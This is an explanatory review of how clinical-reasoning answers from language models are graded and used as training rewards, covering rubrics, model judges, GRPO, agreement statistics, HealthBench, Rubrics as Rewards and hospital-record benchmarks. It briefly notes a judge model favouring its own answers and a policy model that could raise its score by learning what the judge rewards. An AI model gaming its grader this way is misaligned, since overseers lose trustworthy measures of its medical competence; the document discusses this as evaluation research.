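# Grading and training clinical reasoning in language models with rubrics tied to what later happened to the patient

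## How clinical reasoning is graded, and why hospital care is a hard case

Clinical reasoning is how doctors, nurses and pharmacists use what they know about a patient to decide what to do next. Some hospitals now let large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, draft parts of this reasoning. Testing such a model, or training it further, requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but no program can check most advice about hospital patients. Researchers have instead tried exam answer keys, a second model's opinion, lists of criteria, and the record of what later happened to the patient.

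Suppose a patient is being treated with vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections with bacteria that resist many other drugs. The kidneys remove vancomycin from the blood. On the third day, the patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, has risen, and the doctor has to decide whether to change the dose. If kidney function is falling, the drug builds up; if it is recovering, the same dose may soon be too small. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Guidelines for monitoring vancomycin concentrations in adult patients* (2020) list both falling and recovering kidney function as reasons to measure the drug's level in the blood. The range between too little and too much is narrow. Pharmacologists express a patient's exposure as the area under the curve of blood concentration over a day (AUC), and *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin*,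 a Japanese consensus review, found less treatment failure above a value of 400 and more kidney injury above 600. The range may be even narrower in intensive care, where *Relationship between nephrotoxicity and area under the concentration–time curve of vancomycin* linked values between 500 and 600 to kidney injury.

The clinician has the chart up to that hour, but not tomorrow's creatinine or the bacterial culture that the laboratory will report on Thursday. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), a project that turns hospital admissions into test and training cases, uses this same dosing question as an example and models inpatient care as a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a model, nobody sees the patient's true state directly. The clinician sees observations that depend on it (laboratory values, vital signs, scans) and picks an action. The next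 state depends on the current state, the action and chance, and it produces the next observations. A reward measures how good the choices were. Because the state stays hidden, the clinician has to reason from the whole history of observations. For example, a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL has a different meaning in a patient who had 0.9 yesterday than in one who has had 1.6 for years.

### What a hospital record holds

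An electronic health record is the hospital's running file on a patient, and most of its entries are timestamped. Researchers can therefore choose a moment in the record, called the decision point, and give the model only the entries before it. Researchers who need many such records often use MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, and their 546,028 hospital stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). Access requires a course in research with human participants and a signed data use agreement. To protect identities, the curators shift all of a patient's dates by one random offset, which preserves the intervals between events.

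*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes several details of the database that matter for grading. One table lists what a provider ordered. Another, which the hospital introduced between 2014 and 2016, logs each dose that a nurse gave after scanning the patient's wristband, so it shows when a vancomycin dose changed. Trained staff assign diagnosis codes for billing after reading the signed notes, so a model given those codes has in effect been given the diagnosis. The free text consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports. It excludes daily progress notes, where a doctor would explain why she lowered a dose, so the database records the team's actions far better than their reasons. For bacterial cultures, it keeps only the final reading and omits the interim reports that the team had at the time. It includes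 deaths only if they occur within a year of the patient's last discharge.

### Four ways to grade an answer

The oldest method is a closed-form key. Each question has one correct answer, either because it is multiple choice or because the answer is already in the chart, and a program grades the response by string comparison. This is easy to run and gives the same mark every time. But Nagar and colleagues argue that leading models have little room left to improve on exam-style tests, and that scores on them only loosely predict performance in real care. Questions about the chart have a different defect. If the model is given the whole admission record, including a discharge summary that mentions the reduced vancomycin dose, a question about that dose tests only whether the model can find the sentence.

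An open-ended answer has to be read to be graded, and a second language model, called a judge, can do this. A judge is unanchored if it has no reference answer, expert criteria or later patient record to check the answer against. An unanchored judge can grade any answer to any question within seconds, but its scores also reflect its own biases. When Nagar and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of answers that physicians had already compared, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose its own answer over the CLR-voyance model's every time, although the physicians often chose the CLR-voyance model's answer.

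A rubric breaks the judgment into a list of criteria. Each criterion is a statement that the answer either meets or does not, and each has a point weight, which is negative for behaviour that should lose points. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, works this way. A reader can see which part of an answer failed and dispute that part alone. But the grade depends on how well the author wrote the criteria. If no criterion covers kidney function, an answer that spots a kidney problem earns nothing for it, and if a criterion is mistaken, an answer that makes the same mistake earns points for it.

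The remaining method compares the answer with what the record shows after the decision point. Every discharged patient already has such a record, written without a language model in mind. But the hospital team may have been wrong. *Observed Trough-Based Vancomycin Dosing Decisions Versus Model-Predicted Bayesian AUC-Guided Recommendations* (Alghamdi, 2026) compared doctors' dosing decisions for 52 adults on vancomycin in a Saudi hospital with what a dosing calculator, aiming at the guideline AUC range of 400 to 600, would have advised. The doctors kept the dose unchanged in 29 patients, and the calculator would have lowered it in 14 of those. The team's decision to keep a dose is therefore weak evidence that keeping it was right. The disagreement doesn't prove the doctors wrong either, since the calculator worked from a single blood level per patient and such estimates are rough.

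The methods also combine. CLR-voyance, for one, has a language model write the rubric with the later record in view.

### Care actions and health outcomes

Papers in this field use the word "outcome" for both care actions and health outcomes. A care action is something the hospital team did, such as ordering a test or lowering a dose. A health outcome is what became of the patient, such as survival, recovery, kidney failure, or a return to hospital. Research on medical quality has long separated the two, and the classic source is Donabedian (2005), *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, a reprint of a 1966 paper. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, a more recent paper on quality in epidemiology, quotes his definitions of process as the "activities that constitute health care" and outcomes as "changes in individuals and populations that can be attributed to health care". Attributing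 a change to care takes more than a chart contains, because a chart can show that creatinine rose after the dose went up but not whether the dose caused the rise.

Twelve of Alghamdi's patients developed acute kidney injury during treatment. Their doctors had raised the vancomycin dose in four of them, kept it the same in six and lowered it in two. If a model advised raising the dose in one of those four, grading by care actions would mark the advice correct because the team did the same, while grading by health outcomes would mark it wrong because the patient's kidneys were injured. Neither mark is reliable. Failing kidneys clear less vancomycin, so the injury may have come first and raised the drug level, and the study could not exclude other causes of injury. Eight of the twelve had a trough level (the concentration just before the next dose) below 15 mg/L, under the 15 to 20 mg/L that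 doctors traditionally aimed for in severe infections.

When Nagar and colleagues call their rewards "outcome-grounded", they mean care actions: the reference answer has to rest on something the team later did.

### From verdicts to a score

Once a judge has ruled on each criterion, the rubric needs a rule for turning the verdicts into one number. Nagar and colleagues use this one:

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive points), clipped to the range 0 to 1

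Clipping means that any value below 0 becomes 0. The upper limit never comes into play, because the criteria met cannot add up to more than all the positive points together. Here is a made-up rubric for the vancomycin patient:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends lowering the dose or lengthening the interval because creatinine is rising | +10 |
| Asks for a repeat vancomycin level and creatinine | +5 |
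| Suggests an anti-inflammatory painkiller, which can harm the kidneys further | −5 |

The positive points sum to 15. An answer that lowers the dose and asks for the repeat tests scores 15/15, or 1. If it also suggests the painkiller, it drops to 10/15, or 0.67, the same score as an answer that only lowers the dose. The formula penalizes a harmful suggestion and a forgotten blood test equally because the author gave them weights of the same size. An answer that only recommends the painkiller comes to −5/15, which clipping raises to 0, the same score as an answer that meets no criterion.

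### From a score to a training reward

In reinforcement learning the model answers, something scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model under training is the policy model. A score alone does not settle whether an answer deserves encouragement, since 0.67 may be excellent on a hard case and poor on an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced, gets round this by having the policy model answer the same prompt several times and comparing the answers with each other. Each answer receives an advantage:

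advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the policy model writes four answers about the vancomycin patient.

| Answer | Criteria met | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10, +5 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| B | +10 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| C | +10, −5 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| D | −5 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

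The average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.37. The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, in proportion to their advantages, while a penalty term keeps the policy model close to a frozen earlier copy. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so although answer C gave the right advice on the dose, the update makes the words of that advice less likely, along with the words about the painkiller.

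A group in which every answer has the same score produces no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such a group under pass/fail rewards as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that one answer passes and G is the number of answers. If p is 5%, this happens 66% of the time with eight answers and 81% of the time with four. Nagar and colleagues sampled four or eight answers per prompt, while *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64. Rubric scores take more values than pass and fail, so exact ties should be rarer, but clipping brings some of them back. If all four answers in a group score 0 after clipping, the policy model learns nothing about the difference between the useless ones and the harmful ones.

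Dividing by the standard deviation has its own drawback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it enlarges advantages where a group's scores hardly vary. Suppose four nearly identical answers each lower the dose and skip the repeat tests. Each deserves 0.67, but the judge misreads one and credits it with the tests, raising its score to 1. Its advantage is then +1.73, more than answer A earned above for being the best of a mixed group. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so the misread answer gets +0.25 and answer A gets +0.50, which seems a more sensible ranking.

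### Agreement beyond chance

Since one wrong verdict can steer training in this way, it matters how often a judge rules as a physician would. The obvious measure is the percentage of verdicts on which the two agree, and it flatters. Two graders who each say "met" nine times out of ten will agree on 82% of criteria even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

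A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Alghamdi's comparison of doctors with a dosing calculator is a small worked example.

| Doctors' decision | Calculator: raise | Calculator: keep | Calculator: lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 5 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| Keep | 1 | 14 | 14 | 29 |
| Lower | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
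| Total | 6 | 23 | 23 | 52 |

The agreements are on the diagonal and total 5 + 14 + 7 = 26 of 52, or 0.50. Chance agreement is the product of the two sides' shares in each category, summed across categories, which gives (16 × 6 + 29 × 23 + 7 × 23) ÷ 52² = 0.34. Kappa is then (0.50 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.24, which Alghamdi describes as fair.

The gap between percent agreement and kappa can be far wider. Nagar and colleagues tested MedGemma-27B, an open medical model from Google, as a judge of paired answers to spine cases. It matched the joint preference of two orthopaedic surgeons in 78.4% of comparisons, the highest of the five judges on those cases, but its kappa was −0.03. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 79%. The surgeons favoured one model's answers so heavily that a judge could reach nearly 80% agreement by favouring the same model regardless of what its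 answers contained.

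## Criteria written without patient outcomes: HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

The most widely used medical rubrics don't draw on the patient's later record. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria from their own judgment, and a language model wrote those in Rubrics as Rewards from a reference answer.

### How physicians wrote HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model under test has to answer. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and the conversations span 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's news report on the launch, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors' work took 11 months, which *Health-SCORE* (2026), a project on cheaper, reusable criteria, cites as a reason to look for alternatives. The work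 produced 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese.

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), an evaluation of a medical assistant, describes HealthBench's criteria as reflecting "standards of safe and effective medical communication". A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the formula given earlier converts those judgments into a score.

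Every criterion also belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Suppose a user writes that his father has had chest pain since dinner and asks for a short answer. These made-up criteria would cover the five axes:

- accuracy: says that the pain may come from the heart
- completeness: lists other warning signs, such as breathlessness
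- context awareness: asks whether the father has a heart condition
- communication quality: puts the advice to call an ambulance first, in plain words
- instruction following: keeps the answer short

The conversation stops there. HealthBench has no later record of the father, so nobody can check whether the pain came from his heart.

### Checking the judge against physicians

Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but OpenAI also defined 34 consensus criteria that recur across many conversations. Several physicians had to agree that these were relevant. They cover behaviour such as sending patients to hospital in an emergency, asking for missing information, and hedging when the evidence is uncertain. Because these criteria recur, OpenAI could collect many physicians' verdicts on them and compare the judge's verdicts with the physicians'.

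Percent agreement would overstate the judge's accuracy here too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), an analysis of the physicians' verdicts, found that 77% were "met", so a judge that always said "met" would be right that often. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1. The F1 score for a verdict combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) with recall (how often it gives that verdict when it should). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The judge that always says "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is about 0.44.

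Disagreement among the physicians limits what any such check can show. The same analysis covers 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion, on which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts. Nearly every case had two graders, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, so a judge that reproduced one physician's verdicts exactly would still contradict the other about that often. Disagreement was highest on whether an answer sought enough context (30.0%) and lowest on hedging (19.2%), with emergency referrals at 25.8%. If two graders each say "met" 77% of the time, they agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so the physicians' agreement of 77.5% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.36.

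Models have little room left to improve on these 34 criteria. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus*, a leaderboard page, lists a score of 0.947 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI reported itself and nobody has verified. The remaining gap of about 5 points is far smaller than the share of cases on which two doctors disagree, so a further gain would be hard to interpret.

### HealthBench Professional

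In 2026 OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, for questions that clinicians ask in their work, covering consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI made it difficult by including examples in which doctors had deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models, about a third of the total, and by overrepresenting the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The launch scores below come from that report, and the September 2026 scores from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its current flagship model.

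| Source of the answers | Score (%) | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | launch |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | launch |
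| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | launch |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | launch |
| Physicians, with web access and no time limit | 43.7 | launch |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | launch |

Running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with its own search of the medical literature, raised GPT-5.4's score by 11 points at launch. That gain is more than twice the gap between the resulting score and GPT-6 Astra's, so the table reflects differences between products as much as differences between models.

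OpenAI wrote the test, ran the Claude models itself and graded them with GPT-5.4, one of its own models. The earlier finding that GPT-5 always preferred its own answers is a reason for caution, although a judge can show less favouritism when it applies a physician's criteria than when it picks a winner freely. The scores are "length-adjusted", and because they are "unclipped", a harmful answer can score below zero.

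The adjustment for length matters because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Length may also help explain why the physicians scored below every model in the table except Grok 4.20. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers to 285 of their Chinese cases and had other physicians grade them against 30 criteria per case. The average answer met 10.2 of the 30 criteria (34%), while the 11 language models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1%, as graded by an automated judge. Doctors may well be omitting things that matter, but a doctor writing to a colleague also leaves out what the colleague already knows, and unstated knowledge earns no credit under a rubric.

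### Rubrics as Rewards: from a reference answer to criteria

Few groups can hire 262 physicians to write criteria for a training set. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write them instead. The team, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical questions from existing datasets, each with a reference answer. Half are about diagnosis and a sixth about treatment. The questions average 45 words, so they resemble exam questions more than hospital charts.

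For each question, GPT-4o read the reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls as mistakes that the answer avoids, so an answer earns points by avoiding them. One published example asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) and recommends starting with about 150. In shortened form, the rubric looks like this:

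| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why a partial correction comes first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
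| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning such a list into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and a program adds up the weights of those met and divides by the total, here 5.3. An answer that recommends 300 mEq, twice the reference dose, but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that recommends 150 mEq and says nothing else scores 0.19. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list with its labels and gives one rating from 1 to 10. It can decide that a doubled dose outweighs five well-explained steps, but nobody can trace the rating back to particular criteria.

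The experiment compared five rewards, all with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Three of them used criteria.

| Reward | What the judge sees besides the question and answer | How the reward arises |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Likert | Nothing | Rating from 1 to 10 |
| Reference-Likert | The reference answer | Rating from 1 to 10 |
| RaR-Predefined | Generic criteria, the same for every question | Sum with equal weights |
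| RaR-Explicit | Criteria for this question | Weighted sum |
| RaR-Implicit | Criteria for this question | Rating from 1 to 10 |

In Direct-Likert, a judge scores answers without a rubric or reference answer. All the methods were used to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. RaR-Implicit did best overall, with a relative improvement over Direct-Likert of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. RaR-Predefined did poorly because generic criteria such as "response is concise" don't cover what a particular question requires.

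The HealthBench gain may overstate the improvement because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in both training and testing. A policy model could have raised its score just by learning which kinds of answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The science gain is harder to attribute to this, since multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but it is also much smaller.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside support. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the heart-related part of the same question set and tested it on 500 heart-related HealthBench conversations. Its accuracy against the physicians' criteria rose from 0.362 to 0.502, about level with an open OpenAI model of 120 billion parameters. An independent clinician rated 61% of its responses acceptable and fewer than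 2% unsafe. Training on criteria that GPT-4o wrote for short questions therefore improved the model on some of what physicians had asked for in longer conversations.

### What the reference answer adds

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effects of the reference answer and the criteria. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Four of their results fit into a grid.

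| | Without the reference answer | With the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with no criteria | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by criteria | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer but no criteria raises the trained model's score by 7.8 points, and writing criteria without a reference raises it by 8.1. Doing both raises it by 12.0, less than the sum of the two, so the criteria and the reference seem to supply some of the same information. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the judge with a reference answer, but the scores are 32.0% and 31.7%, a gap that could easily be noise. Training the model to imitate expert answers directly gave only 20.4%.

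In the bicarbonate example, the reference supplies the figure of 150 mEq, which a small judge can check for. Any capable model can write "recommends a safe dose" without a reference, but applying that criterion requires knowing which dose is safe. In a separate test, judges of several sizes had to distinguish practitioner-approved answers from deliberately damaged versions. Criteria improved every judge's accuracy, especially that of the smaller ones, and criteria written from reference answers helped more than criteria written without them.

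Using a stronger model to write the criteria partly compensated for not having a reference. Without one, GPT-4o's criteria led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for those of Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is the same size as the policy model. No model without a reference matched the 35.9% reached with criteria that the smaller o3-mini wrote with one. The criteria written by HealthBench's physicians led to a score of 34.8%.

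The pitfalls and importance labels contributed surprisingly little. In a further comparison, the full rubrics scored 37.2%, as did rubrics without pitfalls, while rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls rarely apply because a language model cannot easily predict another model's mistakes. This is a concern for medical use, because the pitfalls are meant to catch harmful advice.

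Any mistakes in the reference answer also carry over into the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues treat reference answers as stand-ins for expert supervision, but either experts or stronger language models may have written them. If 150 mEq were the wrong dose for this man, the rubric would reward the wrong dose, and training would make that advice more likely. Nobody could check the dose with a blood test four hours later, because the question isn't linked to an actual patient.

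### Many criteria, one number

Both HealthBench and explicit aggregation reduce a list of verdicts to a single number, which some researchers think discards useful information. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, tried to avoid this in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. They trained models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the remaining 1,000. They sorted the criteria into five groups, matching HealthBench's axes, and rewarded the policy model for only one group at a time, such as completeness in one stage of training and accuracy in the next. They rewarded a comparison model with the usual weighted average throughout.

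Models trained on one group at a time scored higher at all four sizes, but the gains were small, between 1 and 3 points. Over five runs, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 0.576 compared with 0.556, and the largest, with 14 billion, averaged 0.788 compared with 0.762. The order of the groups also affected the result.

Lan and colleagues explain the gain by variance. If one answer is accurate but incomplete and another is complete but inaccurate, their averages may be almost the same, even though they differ sharply on each group. If the groups have equal weights and the same variance, and every pair of them has the same correlation ρ, then for five groups

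variance of the average = variance of one group × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/5)

which is smaller than the variance of one group unless ρ is 1. Lan and colleagues measured this by sampling 16 answers to each prompt. The averaged reward had a variance of 0.10, and the separate groups had variances between 0.16 and 0.20.

The smaller variance can't be the whole explanation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would not change if averaging only shrank every difference by the same factor. Some of the extra variance may also be noise. With a median of 11 criteria per conversation, one of the five groups often contains only two or three, and a single wrong verdict then moves the score by a third or a half. A more plausible benefit is that the ranking of the answers changes. In the vancomycin example, answer C gave the right dose advice but suggested a harmful painkiller, and training on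 the single score made all of its words less likely. A stage that rewarded only the dose criteria would have reinforced the answer, and the painkiller suggestion would have been penalized in a later stage.

Absolute scores from such experiments mean little outside them. Lan and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.750 or more on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, while Gunjal and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.359 on a similar set. The two experiments used different starting models and different judges. Lan and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model, as the judge in both training and testing.

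Zheng and colleagues raise a different problem with averages: an answer can score points for scattered details and still omit the essential safety check. Their metric gives an answer zero unless it meets at least 10 of its 30 criteria, about as many as their physicians met. The tenth criterion met and each one after it add 1/21 to the score. The 11 models scored between 17.8% and 32.9% on this metric, about 20 points below their plain averages. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a persistent coverage gap, but most of it comes from the formula. If every answer met 52.1% of the criteria, the average for the best model tested, the score would be 31.6% even if no answer omitted anything essential. The metric also counts all 30 criteria equally, so an answer can reach the threshold by meeting ten minor ones and still omit the safety check. Zheng and colleagues leave criterion weights and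 penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Expert consensus as the anchor

The score can only be as good as the criteria, however the points are added up. The strongest argument for letting physicians write the criteria is that much of what makes medical advice good never appears in a patient's record. In the example of the man whose father has chest pain, a hospital record might show that the father arrived at 11 p.m. and had a heart attack, but not whether the reply began by telling the man to call an ambulance or left that until the fourth paragraph. Three of HealthBench's five axes (communication quality, context awareness and instruction following) mostly assess qualities like this.

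Patient outcomes can also fail to reveal unsafe advice. Many patients with rising creatinine could take an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a few days without harm, but recommending it would still be bad advice because it puts some patients' kidneys at risk. A physician who has seen many such patients can give that recommendation a negative weight without waiting for an injury. Physicians can also write criteria for questions that don't involve a patient, such as how a drug works.

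The objection is that agreement among physicians is not evidence that a treatment works. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, compare medical AI today with medicine before the 1990s, when too many decisions depended on the opinions of individual experts. Evidence-based medicine replaced opinion, where it could, with data on patient outcomes. They argue that developers of medical AI have gone back to treating opinion as the truth, even where better data exist. This also limits what a test can detect, because a model would lose points for a correct statement about a treatment if the physicians did not know it was true.

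*GAPS* (2025), a benchmark with automatically written rubrics, makes the narrower criticism that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to the strength of the medical evidence for them, or explain why some criteria have more weight than others. *GAPS* derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines, which rate their evidence. The finding that training went no worse without importance labels suggests that the weights matter less than one might expect, at least when the rubric serves as a reward.

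Kaul and Khurshid checked 1,135 physician-written criteria from HealthBench Professional against guidelines. They found that 881 had support in a guideline, 28 (2.5%) contradicted one, and the other 226, a fifth of the total, fell into neither group. This is fairly reassuring in light of criticism like that in *GAPS*.

Kaul and Khurshid find this much less reassuring because they regard guidelines as another layer of human summary, too coarse to show how a treatment's effect varies between patients. Summaries can also go out of date. When doctors still dosed vancomycin to a target trough level, a physician writing criteria could reasonably have given points for that target, and a model that had learned the newer AUC target would have missed those points.

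Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models on what they call real treatment outcomes, meaning records of a patient's treatment and what happened to the patient afterward. Many of the medical models they surveyed from 2023 onward had been trained on real patients' notes or scans. Only a few small models had been trained on treatments paired with outcomes, and those process sequences of coded events rather than language. Such data could help correct HealthBench's accuracy criteria and some of its completeness criteria, but would be of little use for judging whether a frightened son could understand the reply.

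## Benchmarks built from hospital records: ER-Reason and CliniCARE-Bench

A hospital record can show what doctors did for a real patient, so a benchmark can use it as an answer key that doesn't depend on a panel's opinion. But the question comes from the same record, so a model can copy the answer unless the benchmark's designers keep it out of the text the model sees.

### When the answer is already in the text

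Suppose the vancomycin patient goes home after nine days, with this made-up discharge summary:

> Vancomycin 1,250 mg every 12 hours for a bloodstream infection. Creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.6 on day 3, so we lowered the dose to 750 mg. Creatinine 1.0 at discharge.

A benchmark gives the model this summary and asks whether the patient's kidney function called for a new dose. "Yes, 750 mg" earns full marks. To answer, the model needs only to find the words "lowered the dose", whereas the doctor on day 3 had to judge whether the kidneys were still getting worse, how much drug was in the blood, and how much risk of undertreating the infection to accept. If the summary recorded that the team had raised the dose to 1,500 mg, a model reading it the same way would recommend that dangerous dose, and the answer key would mark it correct.

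Deleting the sentence about the dose may not be enough, because the discharge medication list may still give the dose as 750 mg and the billing codes may include acute kidney injury. In CLR-voyance, Nagar and colleagues instead cut each admission at a random point and hide everything after it.

Another remedy is to release the evidence piece by piece. In MIMIC-CDM, a set of 2,400 MIMIC-IV cases of acute abdominal pain, the model must request examination findings, laboratory results and scans before it names one of four diagnoses. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026), which used these cases to test a diagnostic system, also removed every field that contained the diagnosis. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) covers 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, and it releases the evidence in smaller pieces because a single request in MIMIC-CDM could return the patient's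 whole history. Some hindsight probably remains, since much of this evidence comes from discharge summaries written by clinicians who already knew the diagnosis when they chose which symptoms to mention.

### ER-Reason: five stages of an emergency visit

Mehandru, Zack and colleagues (2025), in *ER-REASON*, turned to the emergency room, where doctors write down more of their reasoning than usual because the next team needs to know which dangerous conditions they have ruled out. Their data come from a large academic medical center and cover 3,984 visits by 3,437 patients between March 2022 and March 2024. The 25,174 notes include the progress notes that MIMIC-IV lacks. The benchmark follows a visit through five stages:

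| Stage | What the model sees | What it produces | What the scoring compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, race, main complaint, vital signs | Urgency on a five-level scale | The level that staff assigned |
| Record review | An earlier discharge summary, main complaint | A one-line summary of the patient | The doctor's own one-liner |
| Initial assessment | Past notes, main complaint, how the patient presents | Conditions to rule out, and the tests that would do so | Explanations that physicians wrote for the study |
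| Treatment | The same | A treatment plan | The same explanations |
| End of visit | An earlier discharge summary or the recorded diagnosis, plus most of the doctor's note from this visit | A diagnosis and a disposition (admit, discharge, transfer and so on) | The recorded diagnosis and disposition |

For the two middle stages, physicians wrote 72 explanations. A program converts both texts into standard medical concepts, so that "CAD" and "coronary artery disease" count as the same thing, and computes

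concept recall = concepts in both texts ÷ concepts in the physician's text

An answer that names every disease in the textbook loses nothing under this formula, because the denominator ignores whatever the model adds.

A later revision of the benchmark instead tests these middle stages with the script concordance test, a method from medical education. The model gets a one-line case and a fixed list of possible diagnoses. At each step it receives one new finding, rates from −2 to +2 how much the finding lowers or raises the likelihood of one diagnosis, and ranks the list again. The scoring compares its ratings and rankings with those of physicians across 194 cases.

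### Does the model see the full stay?

Nagar and colleagues call ER-Reason the closest benchmark to their own but object that it "exposes the full stay on two" of its five decision points. They most likely mean the final diagnosis and the disposition, where the model reads the doctor's note from that same visit.

The prompts in the revised version don't support the objection as worded, though it may fit an earlier version better. For both tasks, Mehandru and colleagues cut the note off at the heading "Final Disposition and ED Course" and replace the name of the recorded diagnosis, or the disposition, with a redaction mark wherever it appears in the remaining text.

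It is still partly right, because the visible part of the note can contain what the doctor learned later in the visit. If the note records that a scan confirmed [redacted] and that a surgeon agreed to an appendectomy, hiding the word "appendicitis" does little to conceal the diagnosis. The disposition prompt also includes the doctor's primary diagnosis, which may not have been settled until shortly before the decision to admit or discharge. So these two tasks are more like filling in missing parts of a finished note than making decisions during a visit.

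The scores suggest that the leak is limited, at least for the diagnosis. All figures are percentages. The last row is calculated from the published counts of urgency levels and dispositions.

| Model | Urgency | Exact diagnosis code | Diagnosis category | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 62.5 | 39.9 | 45.1 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2 | 37.7 | 43.3 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.1 | 34.8 | 40.7 | 68.3 |
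| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.3 | 30.0 | 34.5 | 66.6 |
| Phi-4 | 43.1 | 19.3 | 21.6 | 57.5 |
| The commonest answer every time | 55 | – | – | 58 |

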